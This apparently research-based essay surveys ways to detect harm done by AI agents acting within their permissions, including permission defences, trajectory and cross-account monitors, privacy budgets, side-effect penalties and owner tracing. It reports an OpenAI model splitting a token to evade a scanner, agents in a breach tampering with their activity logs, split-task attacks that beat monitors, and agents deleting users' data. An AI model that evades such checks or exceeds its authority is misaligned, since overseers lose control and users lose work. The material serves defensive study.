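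For the results in the table, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the rules or judged the calls. Permission Assistant and auto mode have no written rules for the task and use a model to judge each call. The fourth column counts the planted attacks for which the defence would have allowed every call the attacker needed.

| Defence | Leakage | Necessary calls allowed | Attacks left open | Tasks completed without and with the defence |
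|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | 10.3% | 90.2% | 34 of 609 | 87.6%, 87.6% |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 70.0% | 16 of 609 | 86.6%, 64.9% |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 71.5% | 46 of 609 | 85.6%, 50.5% |
| Permission Assistant | 8.1% | 96.1% | 25 of 609 | 85.6%, 74.2% |
| Auto mode | 30.1% | not measured | 74 of 581 | 92.4%, 89.0% |
| List of permitted tools | 35.5% | 100% | 99 of 609 | not measured |
| List of exact permitted calls | 0.2% | 91% | 1 of 609 | not measured |

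Rules based on arguments or the origin of data leak far less than a list of tools. The first four defences are too close to rank by leakage, since their confidence intervals overlap, but they differ greatly in how much they reduce task completion. Progent and AC4A leak almost equally, but Progent did not lower the agent's task completion rate, while AC4A lowered it by 35 percentage points.

In one task, the user asks the agent to read a notice from his landlord and adjust his rent payment, which should rise from 1,100 to 1,200. Progent allowed the correct change, but it would also have allowed a rent of 0 or 0.01. CaMeL refused all of these amounts, including the correct one, presumably because the new amount came from a file that other people can write to. Permission Assistant allowed only the correct amount, so on this task a model's judgement did better than either set of rules.

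Progent's revisions reduce leakage. When the researchers froze its list at the start of each task, leakage rose from 10.3% to 16.0%, while the share of necessary calls it allowed hardly changed. But the revisions can also block legitimate work. In 16 cases, Progent allowed a call when the agent took the steps of a task in one order and refused it in another, equally valid order.

Leakage measures opportunities for harm, so it includes needless calls that may be harmless, such as checking the user's bank balance during the rent task. This partly explains Auto mode's poor score, because Anthropic designed it to block dangerous actions, and it should let a balance check through. AgentDojo's own checks confirm only 27% of the labels, and the rest depend on *Ajar*'s construction rules. The standard attack never succeeded against the undefended agent, so the study can't show that reducing leakage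 prevented any harm.

A model writes these rules, so they depend on how it interprets the request, even though Progent enforces its list mechanically. Rerunning the five defences with identical prompts changed between 2% and 9% of the verdicts. AC4A's leakage ranged from 9.6% to 13.6% over three runs. Generating rules for each task therefore saves people from writing them, but brings back the uncertainty of having a model judge each action.

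### Teaching an agent to use less authority

Instead of blocking excessive actions, a developer can train an agent to propose fewer of them. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, give every training task an envelope, which specifies how much authority is sufficient for it. They score authority from 0 to 1 on six dimensions: changing things, running code, reaching outside the environment, reading secrets, breadth of effect, and persistence. If *z* is the highest score that a run reaches on one dimension and *z*′ is the limit in the envelope, then:

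excess = max(*z* − *z*′, 0)

If an agent is asked to read a bug report and suggest a fix, its envelope gives it no authority to change anything, so editing the code exceeds the envelope on the first dimension. Training rewards the agent for completing the task and penalises it for exceeding the envelope.

Tu and Tu trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 1,500 tasks and tested it on 500 others. The share of runs that completed the task without excess authority rose from 64.36% to 98.48%. Most of this gain came from completing more tasks, since the untrained model had failed about 31% of its runs. Training also reduced the share of runs completed with excess authority from 4.56% to 0.79%, a worthwhile improvement but much smaller than the overall gain.

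The 98.48% also comes from the best of three training runs. On a smaller test set, the three scored 86.0%, 97.6% and 86.3%, compared with 61.7% for the untrained model. Training alone made almost no difference on ToolPrivBench, a separate benchmark that tests whether agents pick a more powerful tool than they need. The untrained model did so in 45.2% of scenarios and the trained one in 45.0%. With an explicit instruction to use the least privilege, these rates fell to 41.2% and 37.9%. A further 400 training tasks, half in the style of ToolPrivBench, lowered the rate without the instruction to 38.1%.

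Tu and Tu recommend using the training in addition to permission gates, since it guarantees nothing. It also depends on someone specifying the right envelope for each task. For the branch cleanup, the envelope would have to include authority to delete branches, so deleting the wrong branch would probably score the same on all six dimensions as deleting the right one. Tu and Tu's tests can distinguish such cases because they also compare the final state with the exact one the designers recorded beforehand.

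### A rule for the deleted branches

A server could protect colleagues' work with a rule that uses its own history. For a user *u* and a branch *b*:

allow delete(*u*, *b*) if everyone other than *u* who added work to *b* in the past 90 days has approved its deletion

A monitor can enforce this, because the server records who added what and when, and could record approvals too. Suppose a colleague is on leave for a month and has an unfinished branch on the server. The user's agent includes her branch in its cleanup, the server finds no approval from her, and the command fails. The rule doesn't depend on what the user meant by "old branches" or on why the agent chose the server. It also lets the team delete branches left by somebody who left the company a year ago.

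Now suppose the user created a branch himself, and a colleague's nightly build, which assembles her software, copies a file from it. She has never added anything to the branch, so the rule allows the agent to delete it. When the agent does, her build fails.

The team could extend the rule to everyone who has read the branch. But a backup program reads every branch every night and can't give its approval, so nobody could delete anything until somebody exempted the program. The 90-day period is also a guess. A colleague who takes six months of parental leave would lose her work, and a longer period would protect more branches that nobody wants. The rule would also have to cover overwriting a branch and deleting it through the server's web page.

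### Is the rule merely missing?

The sceptic's best evidence is the last row of the *Ajar* table. A list of exact permitted calls leaked only 0.2% and still let through 91% of the necessary ones, so tight and usable rules do exist for these tasks. But the researchers copied that list from the reference solutions. The four rule-writing and judging systems with the most similar results worked without those solutions, and each leaked at least 40 times as much. Most real tasks have no reference solution until somebody has done them.

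Writing a useful rule in advance requires foreseeing the harm. After Bruno Lemos lost his data, it is easy to think of a rule against running test cleanups on a live database. Many other developers could adopt that rule with little inconvenience, because hardly anyone has a good reason to empty a live database after a test. The failure of the colleague's nightly build is much harder to foresee.

The person who foresees the harm also has to describe it in terms that the system can observe. A server can record who wrote to a branch, but not who would be affected if the branch were lost. A police database cannot record an officer's motive, so a department may know exactly which harm it wants to prevent and still have no rule that distinguishes that harm from legitimate work.

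The rule also needs an owner, because the facts it depends on will change. Employees leave, teams adopt new tools, and a backup program starts reading files it did not read before. If nobody updates the rule, it will start to block legitimate work, and people may switch it off. The sceptic is right about harms that recur in a recognisable form, and a team that has suffered one should write a rule for it. The deleted branches are a partial exception, because a rule can protect the people who wrote to a branch but not everyone who relied on it.

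## How can a harm be detected when no single action contains it?

A rule about deleting branches can work because one command does the damage. Some harms have no such command. An auditor can check every payment in a fraud and find nothing wrong with any of them, because the loss shows only in the total. A detector then has to combine several actions, and how it should combine them depends on how the harm comes about:

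- Small amounts add up, as with the price monitor's millions of queries. A running total can catch this.
- Harmless facts combine to reveal something private. An account of what people have already learned can limit this.
- A person or an agent spreads one harmful task over many ordinary-looking steps. A monitor has to read the steps together.
- The harm arises from the way several parties respond to each other. Somebody has to observe all of them.

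### Payments of $950

Suppose a company lets an employee approve payments of up to $1,000, and he pays an accomplice's firm $950 nine times in one month. Every payment passes the check, and the company loses $8,550. A running total adds up the payments *x* over a fixed period and compares the sum with a second limit, L:

T = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ; raise an alarm if T > L

If L is $5,000 per supplier in any 30 days, the sixth payment triggers the alarm, because it brings T to $5,700.

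The designer has to decide what to add up. If the employee divides the nine payments equally among three suppliers, each supplier receives $2,850, which is below the limit. A total for each employee would still reach it. American banks face a similar problem. They must report cash transactions above $10,000, and they must add together one day's transactions if they know that these were made by or for the same person. The total therefore depends on how well the bank knows its customers.

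The period matters too. An employee who makes one $950 payment a week never has more than five in any 30 days, or $4,750. No alarm goes off, and the company loses $49,400 in a year. The cumulative sum, a method from factory quality control, avoids a fixed period:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *k*)

Here *x*ₜ is the spending in week *t*, and *k* is an allowance slightly above normal spending. Say the company normally pays a supplier $600 a week and sets *k* at $700. In a normal week, S falls by $100, but never below zero. If somebody starts padding the invoices by $250 a week, S rises from zero by $150 a week and passes an alarm level of $1,500 in the eleventh week, after a loss of $2,750. A lower alarm level would catch the padding sooner, but it would also cause more false alarms when honest spending runs high for a few weeks.

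### Postcode, birth date and sex

In the 1990s, a Massachusetts agency released hospital records of state employees without their names but with each patient's postcode, birth date and sex. For $20, Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, bought the Cambridge voter list, which gave the same three details along with names. Six people on the list shared the governor's birth date, three of them were men, and only one lived in his postcode. Sweeney could therefore pick out the governor's medical record.

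Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, estimated from the 1990 census that ZIP code, birth date and sex together single out 87% of Americans. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, estimated 63% from the 2000 census. Even at 63%, removing names is poor protection. A monitor that checked the hospital records before their release would have found no named patients. To detect the risk, it would have needed information about a list, sold by someone else, that linked the same details to names.

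The same thing can happen within one database. Suppose a health service answers only questions about large groups. Someone asks how many of a hospital's 400 employees have diabetes, and the answer is 31. He then asks how many employees other than the director have it, and the answer is 30. Both questions are allowed because the groups are large, but together the answers reveal that the director has diabetes.

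Differential privacy, which Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2006) introduced in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, deals with this by adding random noise to each answer. Let D and D′ be two databases that differ in one person's record, and let M be the procedure that produces the answer. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of answers *R*:

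P(M(D) ∈ *R*) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ *R*)

A small ε means the answer depends very little on any one person. With ε = 0.1, including the director's record can make any answer at most about 11% more likely. For a count, the system can achieve this by adding noise with a standard deviation of about 14, so the difference between the two diabetes counts would reveal almost nothing.

Someone could ask the same question 100 times and average the answers, which would cut the noise to about 1.4, so the system must also limit total disclosure. If the answers have privacy losses of ε₁, ε₂ and so on, their combined loss is at most ε₁ + ε₂ + …, so the system can keep a running total. With a privacy budget of 1 and a loss of 0.1 per question, it answers ten questions and then stops.

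The privacy budget is attractive for dealing with harm within permissions because nobody has to work out who is snooping. For the same reason, an honest researcher who asks the eleventh question gets no answer. The noise also makes small counts useless, since an error of 14 hardly matters in a count of 31,000 but is nearly half of a count of 31. If two hospitals hold the same patient's records and keep separate budgets, nobody records the combined loss of privacy. A budget is also much harder to keep for an AI agent that answers in sentences than for counts and averages.

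### Reading the steps together

A harmful task can also consist of steps that each look routine. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) describes an agent that summarises a secret setting in a weekly digest. In a later session, an agent attaches the digest to a status update for someone outside, and by then nothing marks the text as coming from a protected source.

OpenAI gives an example from its long-running internal model. When a scanner blocked an attempt that contained an access token, the model split the token into two pieces so that the whole never appeared in one place. The model evaded an enforced check, so this is not a case of harm within permissions, but it persuaded OpenAI that monitoring single actions was no longer enough.

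One option is to give the judge the whole trajectory so far, *a*₁ to *a*ₜ, instead of only the latest action *a*ₜ. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested this on 1,165 synthetic conversations. In about half of them, a user split a harmful goal into smaller requests, typically seven. A monitor that received only the agent's current message caught 78.4% of the harmful conversations, and one that received everything up to that point caught 95.6%. Both flagged at most 10% of the harmless conversations.

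Context clearly helps, but 78.4% is surprisingly high for harms that supposedly can't be seen in one message. In most of these conversations, at least one of the agent's messages was apparently suspicious enough on its own. A single model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated the tools, so real records may be quite different.

What the monitor detects also depends on what it is asked to judge. When asked to judge the overall intent of the tasks, it did hardly better than chance at separating prompt injection from harmless work. It caught 99.7% of the injections, and still caught 94.3% of the split tasks, when it was given the same record but asked to judge the agent's current action.

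### How much should a monitor remember?

Long records are hard to judge because a clue may be rare or may matter only many steps later. A monitor with a short memory can discard an early clue before a later action makes it meaningful. *TRACE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that one memory-based method's safety score fell from 78% to 55% as conversations grew longer. The paper's own system, which reads the full record together with a compressed version, fell only from 79% to 76%. But it judges complete records, so it is better suited to reviewing actions afterward than to deciding whether to allow the next one.

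Skill at judging whole records doesn't guarantee skill at judging single steps, or vice versa. *StepGuard* (2026) reports a model that is 83.0% accurate on whole records and 84.8% accurate on single steps, but it also mentions another guard model whose training made it better at judging whole records and worse at judging steps.

Azarafrooz compared three ways of detecting attacks that span several sessions. The same Claude model judged each session alone, the complete log of all sessions, or the 50 fragments that a program ranked as most important. In a harder version of the test, another model reworded the suspicious sessions to make each look harmless on its own.

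| What the judge received | Attacks caught (of 26) | Attacks caught after rewording (of 26) | False alarms on difficult harmless cases (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 | 14 | 9 |
| The complete log | 23 | 13 | 7 |
| 50 selected fragments | 25 | 19 | 3 |

The fall from 26 to 14 partly reflects the study's design, because the rewording targeted that judge. The judge given the complete log had all the evidence, and the log fitted comfortably within the model's context limit, but it caught no more attacks than the judge that read sessions separately. Irrelevant material seems to have hidden the connections. The better result with the 50 fragments is only suggestive, because the study used 26 attacks and one model family and had a single author, who works at the company Intrinsec AI.

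### Linking separate accounts

If someone spreads a task over several accounts, even a perfect reader of one account's history will miss the rest. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that links accounts by the content of their requests:

1. An ordinary monitor gives each request a suspicion score.
2. A program converts the request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups it with similar requests from any account.
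3. When a group has collected enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reads them together and decides whether they belong to one harmful project.

Brown and colleagues mixed simulated attacks on test systems with harmless records of agents at work. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, their monitor caught 65.8% of the attacks and interrupted 1.47% of the harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor with the same false positive rate caught 55%. At ten to one, their monitor caught between 81.1% and 87.2%, compared with 75.0% for the ordinary one. The advantage is modest, and both monitors do worse as the proportion of harmless conversations grows, which is worrying because a large AI company has far more than 100 for each harmful one.

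### Twenty-one out of 610

Evidence from real work comes mainly from companies that build or sell monitors. Snowflake, a cloud data company, is developing a trajectory-level detector for its customers and tried it on its own employees' AI sessions. Reviewers examined 610 sessions that the detector had flagged:

- 21 were confirmed detections.
- 2 were candidates.
- 26 needed more context.
- 561 were authorised engineering or security work.

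The precision was therefore about 3.4%, or 8.0% if every candidate and unresolved case turned out to be harmful. Much of the legitimate work, such as checking permissions or reviewing defences, looked risky. Snowflake says these figures do not measure accuracy in production. The figures also do not show how many harmful sessions the detector missed, since the detector chose the 610.

In a separate post, Snowflake describes a two-stage version. A small model screens the trajectories, and a stronger one examines the suspicious ones using information about each person's role and authorisation. In about 12,000 trajectories from engineering staff, the system flagged three users. Two were doing ordinary software development. In the third case, an agent had shut down a process for everyone in a shared cloud workspace. If the agent had the right to do this, as seems likely, the case is a good example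 of harm within permissions. But a single command could have shut down the process, so the case is weak evidence that the detector finds harms spread over many steps.

Snowflake now checks about 18,000 trajectories a day and flags fewer than 0.2% of them, or at most about 36. A security team could review that many, but if precision is similar to the first trial's, the team would find about one real case a day.

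OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents covers much more. According to IT Brief UK, the monitor examined tens of millions of trajectories in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests. OpenAI says the monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately. This is encouraging, but employees are least likely to notice and report harms that are spread over many steps.

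### Prices that no one agreed on

In the remaining cases, the full record of one party's actions may contain nothing wrong. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated sellers whose programs set prices by trial and error. The programs couldn't communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate. They still learned to charge more than competing sellers would. The team measured this as a share of the possible gain:

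Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

Here π is the average profit, π_N the profit under competition, and π_M the profit if the sellers acted as a monopoly. Δ was typically between 70% and 90%. To find out why prices stayed high, the team forced one program to cut its price. Its rival responded by cutting its own price, and both programs then gradually raised their prices again. Undercutting was unprofitable because each program had learned to punish it.

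The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this in a very simple market, so the experiment doesn't show how often it happens in real ones. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) found that where two German petrol stations competed, profit margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted pricing software. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), agents based on language models also reached high prices in simulations, and did so much faster.

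A regulator with copies of both programs could repeat the forced price cut. Detecting the harm from a list of prices alone is harder, because prices also rise together when the sellers' costs rise. Competition law adds a further difficulty, since it mostly forbids agreements, and two programs that never communicated may not have made one.

### Orders meant to be cancelled

Financial regulators have more experience inferring intent from patterns. In spoofing, a trader who wants to buy cheaply places large sell orders that he intends to cancel. Other traders take them as a sign of falling demand and lower their prices. He then buys at the lower price and cancels the large orders. Exchanges allow cancellations, and honest traders cancel most of their orders, so a single cancellation doesn't prove spoofing. Since 2010, American law has forbidden placing an order with the intent to cancel it.

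In 2015, a jury convicted the trader Michael Coscia of spoofing. On one exchange, about 36% of his small orders led to trades, compared with 0.08% of his large ones. This difference is hard to explain if he wanted both kinds filled. The prosecutors also had testimony from the programmer who wrote his software.

An exchange can find such patterns because it records every order. AI agents that deal with each other across companies have no equivalent record. Chetan Arora of Monash University told The Indian Express that no single company can follow the whole chain of activity, because half of it happens on somebody else's system. Even within one company, a group of agents can be harder to judge than its members. Arora says that none of the roughly 700 OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face breach looked suspicious individually. The breach broke enforced permissions, but monitoring each agent separately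 would be just as weak against a group that stayed within its permissions. A group-level monitor would depend on the agents' activity records, and about one in five of the agents in the breach tried to tamper with theirs.

### Memory, identity, privacy and delay

Longer records take more computation to check. *AgentTrust* (2026) puts a typical Claude Code session at 100,000 tokens (word fragments) or more. If a session has 200 steps of 500 tokens each, a monitor that rereads everything at every step processes about ten million tokens, 100 times the length of the session. *AgentTrust* reduces this by storing earlier results and rechecking only what has changed. Brown and colleagues send only rare cases to a slower model, so about 99% of requests have almost no extra delay.

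Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, found that without a reliable way to link identities, none of the monitors they tested could both stop harm spread over many accounts and spare ordinary users. Stronger identity checks can help link actions to a person, but they reduce access and privacy.

These monitors also read a lot of innocent activity. Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions". Most of the models they tested as monitors flagged 28% to 48% of conversations in which the agent refused as soon as a request became harmful and no harm followed. In Brown and colleagues' test, a false positive rate of 1.47% would mean about 400 interruptions in 27,200 harmless conversations. It helps that Snowflake removes names and access keys before its models read a session, but reviewers still had to look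 through 561 sessions of authorised work.

*Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (2026) proposes a method that first measures, without using identities, whether an overall result looks distorted, and only then checks whether the same accounts keep appearing where the distortion occurs. Delaying the identity check exposes fewer people at the start. But the method can't settle who is to blame, since a distorted result doesn't prove coordination, and an account can appear repeatedly for innocent reasons.

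The last drawback is delay, because evidence spread over many actions takes time to accumulate. Pramod and colleagues counted an alarm as well timed if it came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the harmful goal. The monitor that had caught 95.6% of split tasks raised a well-timed alarm in only 16.6% of them, even at its most favourable threshold, and the best monitor reached 49.5%. Most of the badly timed alarms came too early, often at preparatory steps, when the user might still have had an innocent purpose.

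Training could improve the timing, but according to *StepSafe* (2026), the usual training data labels steps or whole trajectories as unsafe without recording when the risk first became visible or when the harm could last have been prevented. A running total can detect a harm only after part of it has occurred. In the example of the $950 payments, the company can block the sixth payment, but only after paying out $4,750. It may recover that money, but if an agent leaks a client list a few names at a time, the company can't undo the leaks that happened before detection.

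## Can the damage be detected instead of the action?

Another way to catch harm is to check the things that could be damaged and raise an alarm when they aren't as they should be. A shopkeeper does this when he counts his stock. If he starts the month with 500 bottles of wine, receives 200 and sells 430, he should have 270. If he counts 262, he knows eight are missing without having seen anybody take or drop a bottle.

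Detecting the damage is an attractive approach to harm within permissions, because a harmful and a harmless use of the same right can look identical in a log but have different effects. The detector also needs no list of ways to do damage. An agent can destroy a branch by deleting it, by overwriting it or through the server's web page, and in each case the work is gone.

### Counts and balances

An invariant is a statement that should stay true whatever happens. In double-entry bookkeeping, for example, total debits always equal total credits. A reconciliation compares two separate records of the same thing, such as a company's ledger and its bank's statement. Database administrators can do something similar with row counts:

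rows now = rows before + recorded additions − recorded deletions

A correct total is weak evidence that the data is undamaged. If the Replit agent had replaced the 1,206 records it deleted with the same number of invented ones, the row count would not have changed. A checksum, a short number computed from the contents of the rows, would almost certainly have changed. But a checksum also changes after every legitimate edit, so it suits data that should stay fixed, such as last year's accounts.

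*Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases in which people defrauded the organisations they worked for. Account reconciliation first exposed about 5% of the frauds, after a median of 8 months, compared with 12 months for all cases. A low share is to be expected, because many frauds leave matching records. If a company pays a false invoice, both its ledger and its bank statement show the payment. In 7% of cases, the culprit had forced or altered a reconciliation, which is easier when the same person keeps both records.

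### Forty branches before, 28 after

Suppose a monitor records the name, author and latest version of every branch on the team's server before and after the agent's cleanup. There were 40 branches before and 28 after. The user asked for deletions, so the loss of 12 branches could be a success. The monitor therefore compares the names of the deleted branches with the request, and finds that nine match it and three belong to colleagues.

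*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) turns this subtraction into a test for AI agents. If W is the set of changes an agent made and A the set of changes the user authorised, the "collateral damage" is:

W \ A, meaning everything in W that is not in A

Here W has 12 members, A covers nine of them, and the damage is the other three. The test covers 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and specifies A for each. In 2,211 runs across eleven models, 15.2% included at least one unauthorised change, as did 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 met the goal about equally often (87.6% and 88.1%), but DeepSeek made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of its runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%.

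Much of the total comes from ambiguous requests, for which A is empty, so any change before a clarifying question counts. On the clear requests, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change. The test also counts harmless changes, so an unrequested comment on a ticket is collateral damage. Three outside annotators reached a clear majority on 78 changes, and that majority agreed with the designers' boundary on 72 of them, but the annotators were split on some others.

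Outside a benchmark, somebody still has to determine A, and "clean up old branches" is still ambiguous. But working out A is easier than approving the command in advance, because the reviewer sees the names of 12 branches and their authors rather than just a pattern. The server can also message the three colleagues, who know better than any monitor whether they need the branches.

*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) checks only the final state of the files. In one task, an agent has to append one file to another with a script that can be run repeatedly without adding the same text twice. One agent produced a correct merged file but emptied the user's source file so that there was nothing left to add. Across 150 tasks, four recent models produced the correct result 95.1% of the time, but produced it without the tested harm only 37.0% of the time.

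Chen and colleagues had other models reword each request up to five times until an agent caused harm, so the second figure doesn't estimate ordinary risk. Human checkers judged 21 of 25 sampled tasks valid. The tests take few resources to run and are repeatable, but each checks for one harm specified beforehand. They also miss temporary changes. If an agent makes a private folder public for a minute and then restores the setting, the final state is correct even if a stranger has copied the folder.

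### Files that nobody should open

A decoy is a file, record or password that nobody has a legitimate reason to touch, so any use of it is suspicious. A company might leave a file called "client list, full" in a shared folder and raise an alarm when anyone opens it. Decoys help with the base-rate problem because honest people rarely set off the alarm.

Suppose that one employee in 1,000 steals data in a given year, that 30% of thieves open the decoy, and that one honest employee in 10,000 opens it by accident. About 75% of the employees who open it would then be thieves, a far higher share than the anomaly detectors achieved. But the decoy would miss 70% of the thieves, including the employee who already knows where the real client list is.

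An opened decoy is also weak evidence of intent. An authorised user may have been curious, and a backup program or an AI agent that reads every file in a folder will open the decoy along with the rest. The use of a decoy password is stronger evidence, because somebody had to find it and then try it. A decoy can also test why someone runs a search. A police department could create a record for a licence plate that belongs to no car and have someone offer an officer money to look it up. No honest investigation would lead to that plate. But this tests only one officer, whom the department already suspects, and doesn't show whether his earlier searches were legitimate.

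Decoys work badly for the branch cleanup. An agent that deletes old branches too freely would delete an old decoy branch, but so would a team that had agreed to delete all old branches.

### Side effects in a world of vases

In the late 2010s, AI researchers tried to measure damage without listing what counts as damage. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, considered agents that learn by earning a reward, and subtracted a penalty for disturbing the surroundings:

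total reward = *r* − β × *d*(*s*; *s*′)

Here *r* is the reward for the task, *s* is the state after the agent's action, *s*′ is a baseline state for comparison, *d* measures the disturbance, and β sets how much it matters. Their measure, relative reachability, is the average loss of access to other states:

*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1/N) × Σ max(R(*s*′; *x*) − R(*s*; *x*), 0)

The sum runs over all N possible states *x*. In the simplest version, R(*s*; *x*) is 1 if the agent can get from *s* to *x* and 0 if it can't.

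For example, if a room has two vases, each either intact or broken, an agent that starts with both intact can reach four states. Once it breaks one vase, it can no longer reach two of those states, so *d* is 2/4, or 0.5. If it breaks both, it can no longer reach three, and *d* is 0.75. With β at 0.4, the penalty for breaking one vase is 0.2, so an agent that would gain only 0.1 by taking the shortest path walks around the vase. An agent that gets a reward of 1 for making an omelette still breaks the eggs, because the penalty can never exceed 0.4.

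Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measured the change in the agent's ability to pursue other goals, which they called attainable utility:

penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) − Qᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

adjusted reward = R(*s*, *a*) − λ × penalty / Σ Qᵢ(*s*, ∅)

Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the most reward the agent could expect from goal *i* after taking action *a*, and ∅ means doing nothing. Suppose there are three other goals, worth 10, 6 and 4 if the agent does nothing, and deleting a branch cuts the second to 1. The penalty is 5, which becomes 0.25 when divided by the goals' original total of 20. With λ at 0.67, the default in the experiments, the deletion reduces the agent's reward by about 0.17. The other goals can be random, and as few as five were enough to prevent a side effect. Turner and colleagues explain that a broken object interferes with many goals at once, probably including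 the one the designer intended.

Both measures need a baseline, and each obvious choice can reward strange behaviour.

| Baseline | Compares the present with | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world before the agent began | An agent takes sushi off a restaurant's conveyor belt to stop a customer eating it, because eating is irreversible |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | An agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt, then puts it back to break, as it would have without the agent |
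| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped its latest action | Putting a vase on the belt seems harmless, because it hasn't broken yet |

Krakovna and colleagues fixed the third problem by simulating what would happen next if the agent did nothing more. The branch monitor has the first problem. It compares the branches before and after the cleanup, so if a colleague deletes her own branch in the meantime, it attributes the deletion to the agent.

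Both teams tested their measures on small grids, in which an agent moved one square at a time past boxes, vases and conveyor belts. These experiments are now mainly of historical interest, since nobody can compute the values these measures need for every state of a company's servers. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the penalty to language-model agents by replacing the computed values with scores from several overseers, and adjusts the penalty's strength as mistakes occur.

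The original measures have a more basic weakness for harm within permissions because they don't account for who authorised what. Permanently deleting any of the 12 branches removes something, so each of the nine deletions the user wanted may incur about the same penalty as each of the three he didn't. A small λ would let the agent delete all 12, while a large one would stop the cleanup. In the grids, the agent never reached its goal when λ was above 1.

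### Practising first and deleting later

Damage matters less if people can undo it, and several ordinary precautions give them time to. A dry run lists what a command would do without running it, so the user would see the 12 names before losing anything. Wu and colleagues' system tests commands more thoroughly by running each one in an isolated copy. In a staged change, the agent deletes one or two branches and waits a day before deleting the rest. With soft deletion, the server hides a deleted branch but keeps it for a fixed period.

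A colleague who returns from three weeks' leave to find her branch deleted can restore it in two minutes if the server keeps deleted branches for 30 days, but has lost her work if it keeps them for only 14. Suppose lost work takes a day (480 minutes) to redo and owners notice 90% of wrongful deletions in time. The average loss is then 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 480, or about 50 minutes, almost all of it from deletions not noticed in time. Telling owners at once would therefore help much more than making restoration faster.

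A backup also has to be out of the agent's reach, which PocketOS's backups were not. An agent that has to free disk space might reasonably start by emptying the recycle bin, so only a separate account should be able to delete things permanently.

Evidence on recovery is patchy and comes from incident reports, such as the one about Lemkin's Replit data. *Task Success Is Not Enough* tested precautions in a more controlled way, on 115 tasks. A prompt that required confirmation reduced unauthorised changes by 52% to 71% for three models, but it also lowered their task completion rates by 13 to 17 percentage points. A prompt that required a structured preview of each change lowered completion rates less, but it clearly reduced unauthorised changes for only one model. Both prompts work only if the agent follows them, so they are weaker than a server that enforces a delay.

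### People who notice

Tips exposed 43% of the frauds in ACFE's survey, compared with 15% for internal audit, the next most common method. Employees provided 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%. Tips have been the most common detection method in every edition of the survey since 1996.

People affected by a harm have information that no log contains. A colleague knows she needed her branch, and a customer knows he never received the goods on his invoice. A whistle-blower may have lost nothing but can recognise that a payment makes no sense. All of them can notice the problem without knowing which rule the culprit followed or broke.

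The 43% is a share of only the frauds that investigators learned about. If investigators find half of all frauds, tips expose about 21% of the total. Tips also come late. The frauds they exposed had lasted a median of 12 months, and the typical fraud in the survey cost $9,400 a month. Organisations with a formal way to report fraud had a median loss of $100,000 and a median duration of 11 months, compared with $150,000 and 17 months for those without one. These figures are consistent with hotlines helping, but organisations that set them up probably take other precautions too.

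A company that runs AI agents could easily copy this. When an agent deletes somebody else's branch, the server could send the branch's author a notification that names the person who sent the agent and offers to restore the branch. This would work inside one company, where the server can identify both people. Someone harmed by a stranger's agent over the internet usually doesn't know whom to tell.

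### Whose agent was it?

The evidence that would identify an agent's owner is split between two parties. The victim sees only what the agent does, as with the price monitor. The company that hosts the model has the account and a log of what the model read, but can't tell which of its many sessions caused the harm. *Who Owns This Agent?*, which first appeared in May 2026, proposes a way to connect them:

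1. A victim reports the agent to an authority, such as the police or a platform's abuse team.
2. The authority puts a marker where the agent will read it, for example a made-up reference code in a reply to its message.
3. It notes the time and asks the model companies to search their logs for the marker within a narrow window.
4. A company that finds it can identify the account and warn or suspend the owner.

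An exact code is enough if the owner isn't trying to hide and the code reaches the model intact. A dishonest owner can destroy the code by having a program reword everything the agent reads. The authority can instead use features of meaning and style, such as an angry caller who talks about a certain subject. It picks a secret combination of five features, and the company looks for sessions with at least three or four of them.

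| What the agent was doing | Marked sessions found | Found after the owner rewrote known features | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading web pages | 96.9% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Holding conversations | 96.4% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Attacking test websites | 96.4% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

If 1,000 conversations are under way in the search window, a false match rate of 1.5% produces about 15 false matches alongside the right one. A stricter setting with nine features cuts this to about two, but finds only 79.0% of the marked conversations. The method therefore gives an investigator a list to check. The test conversations were synthetic, so real ones may be harder to tell apart.

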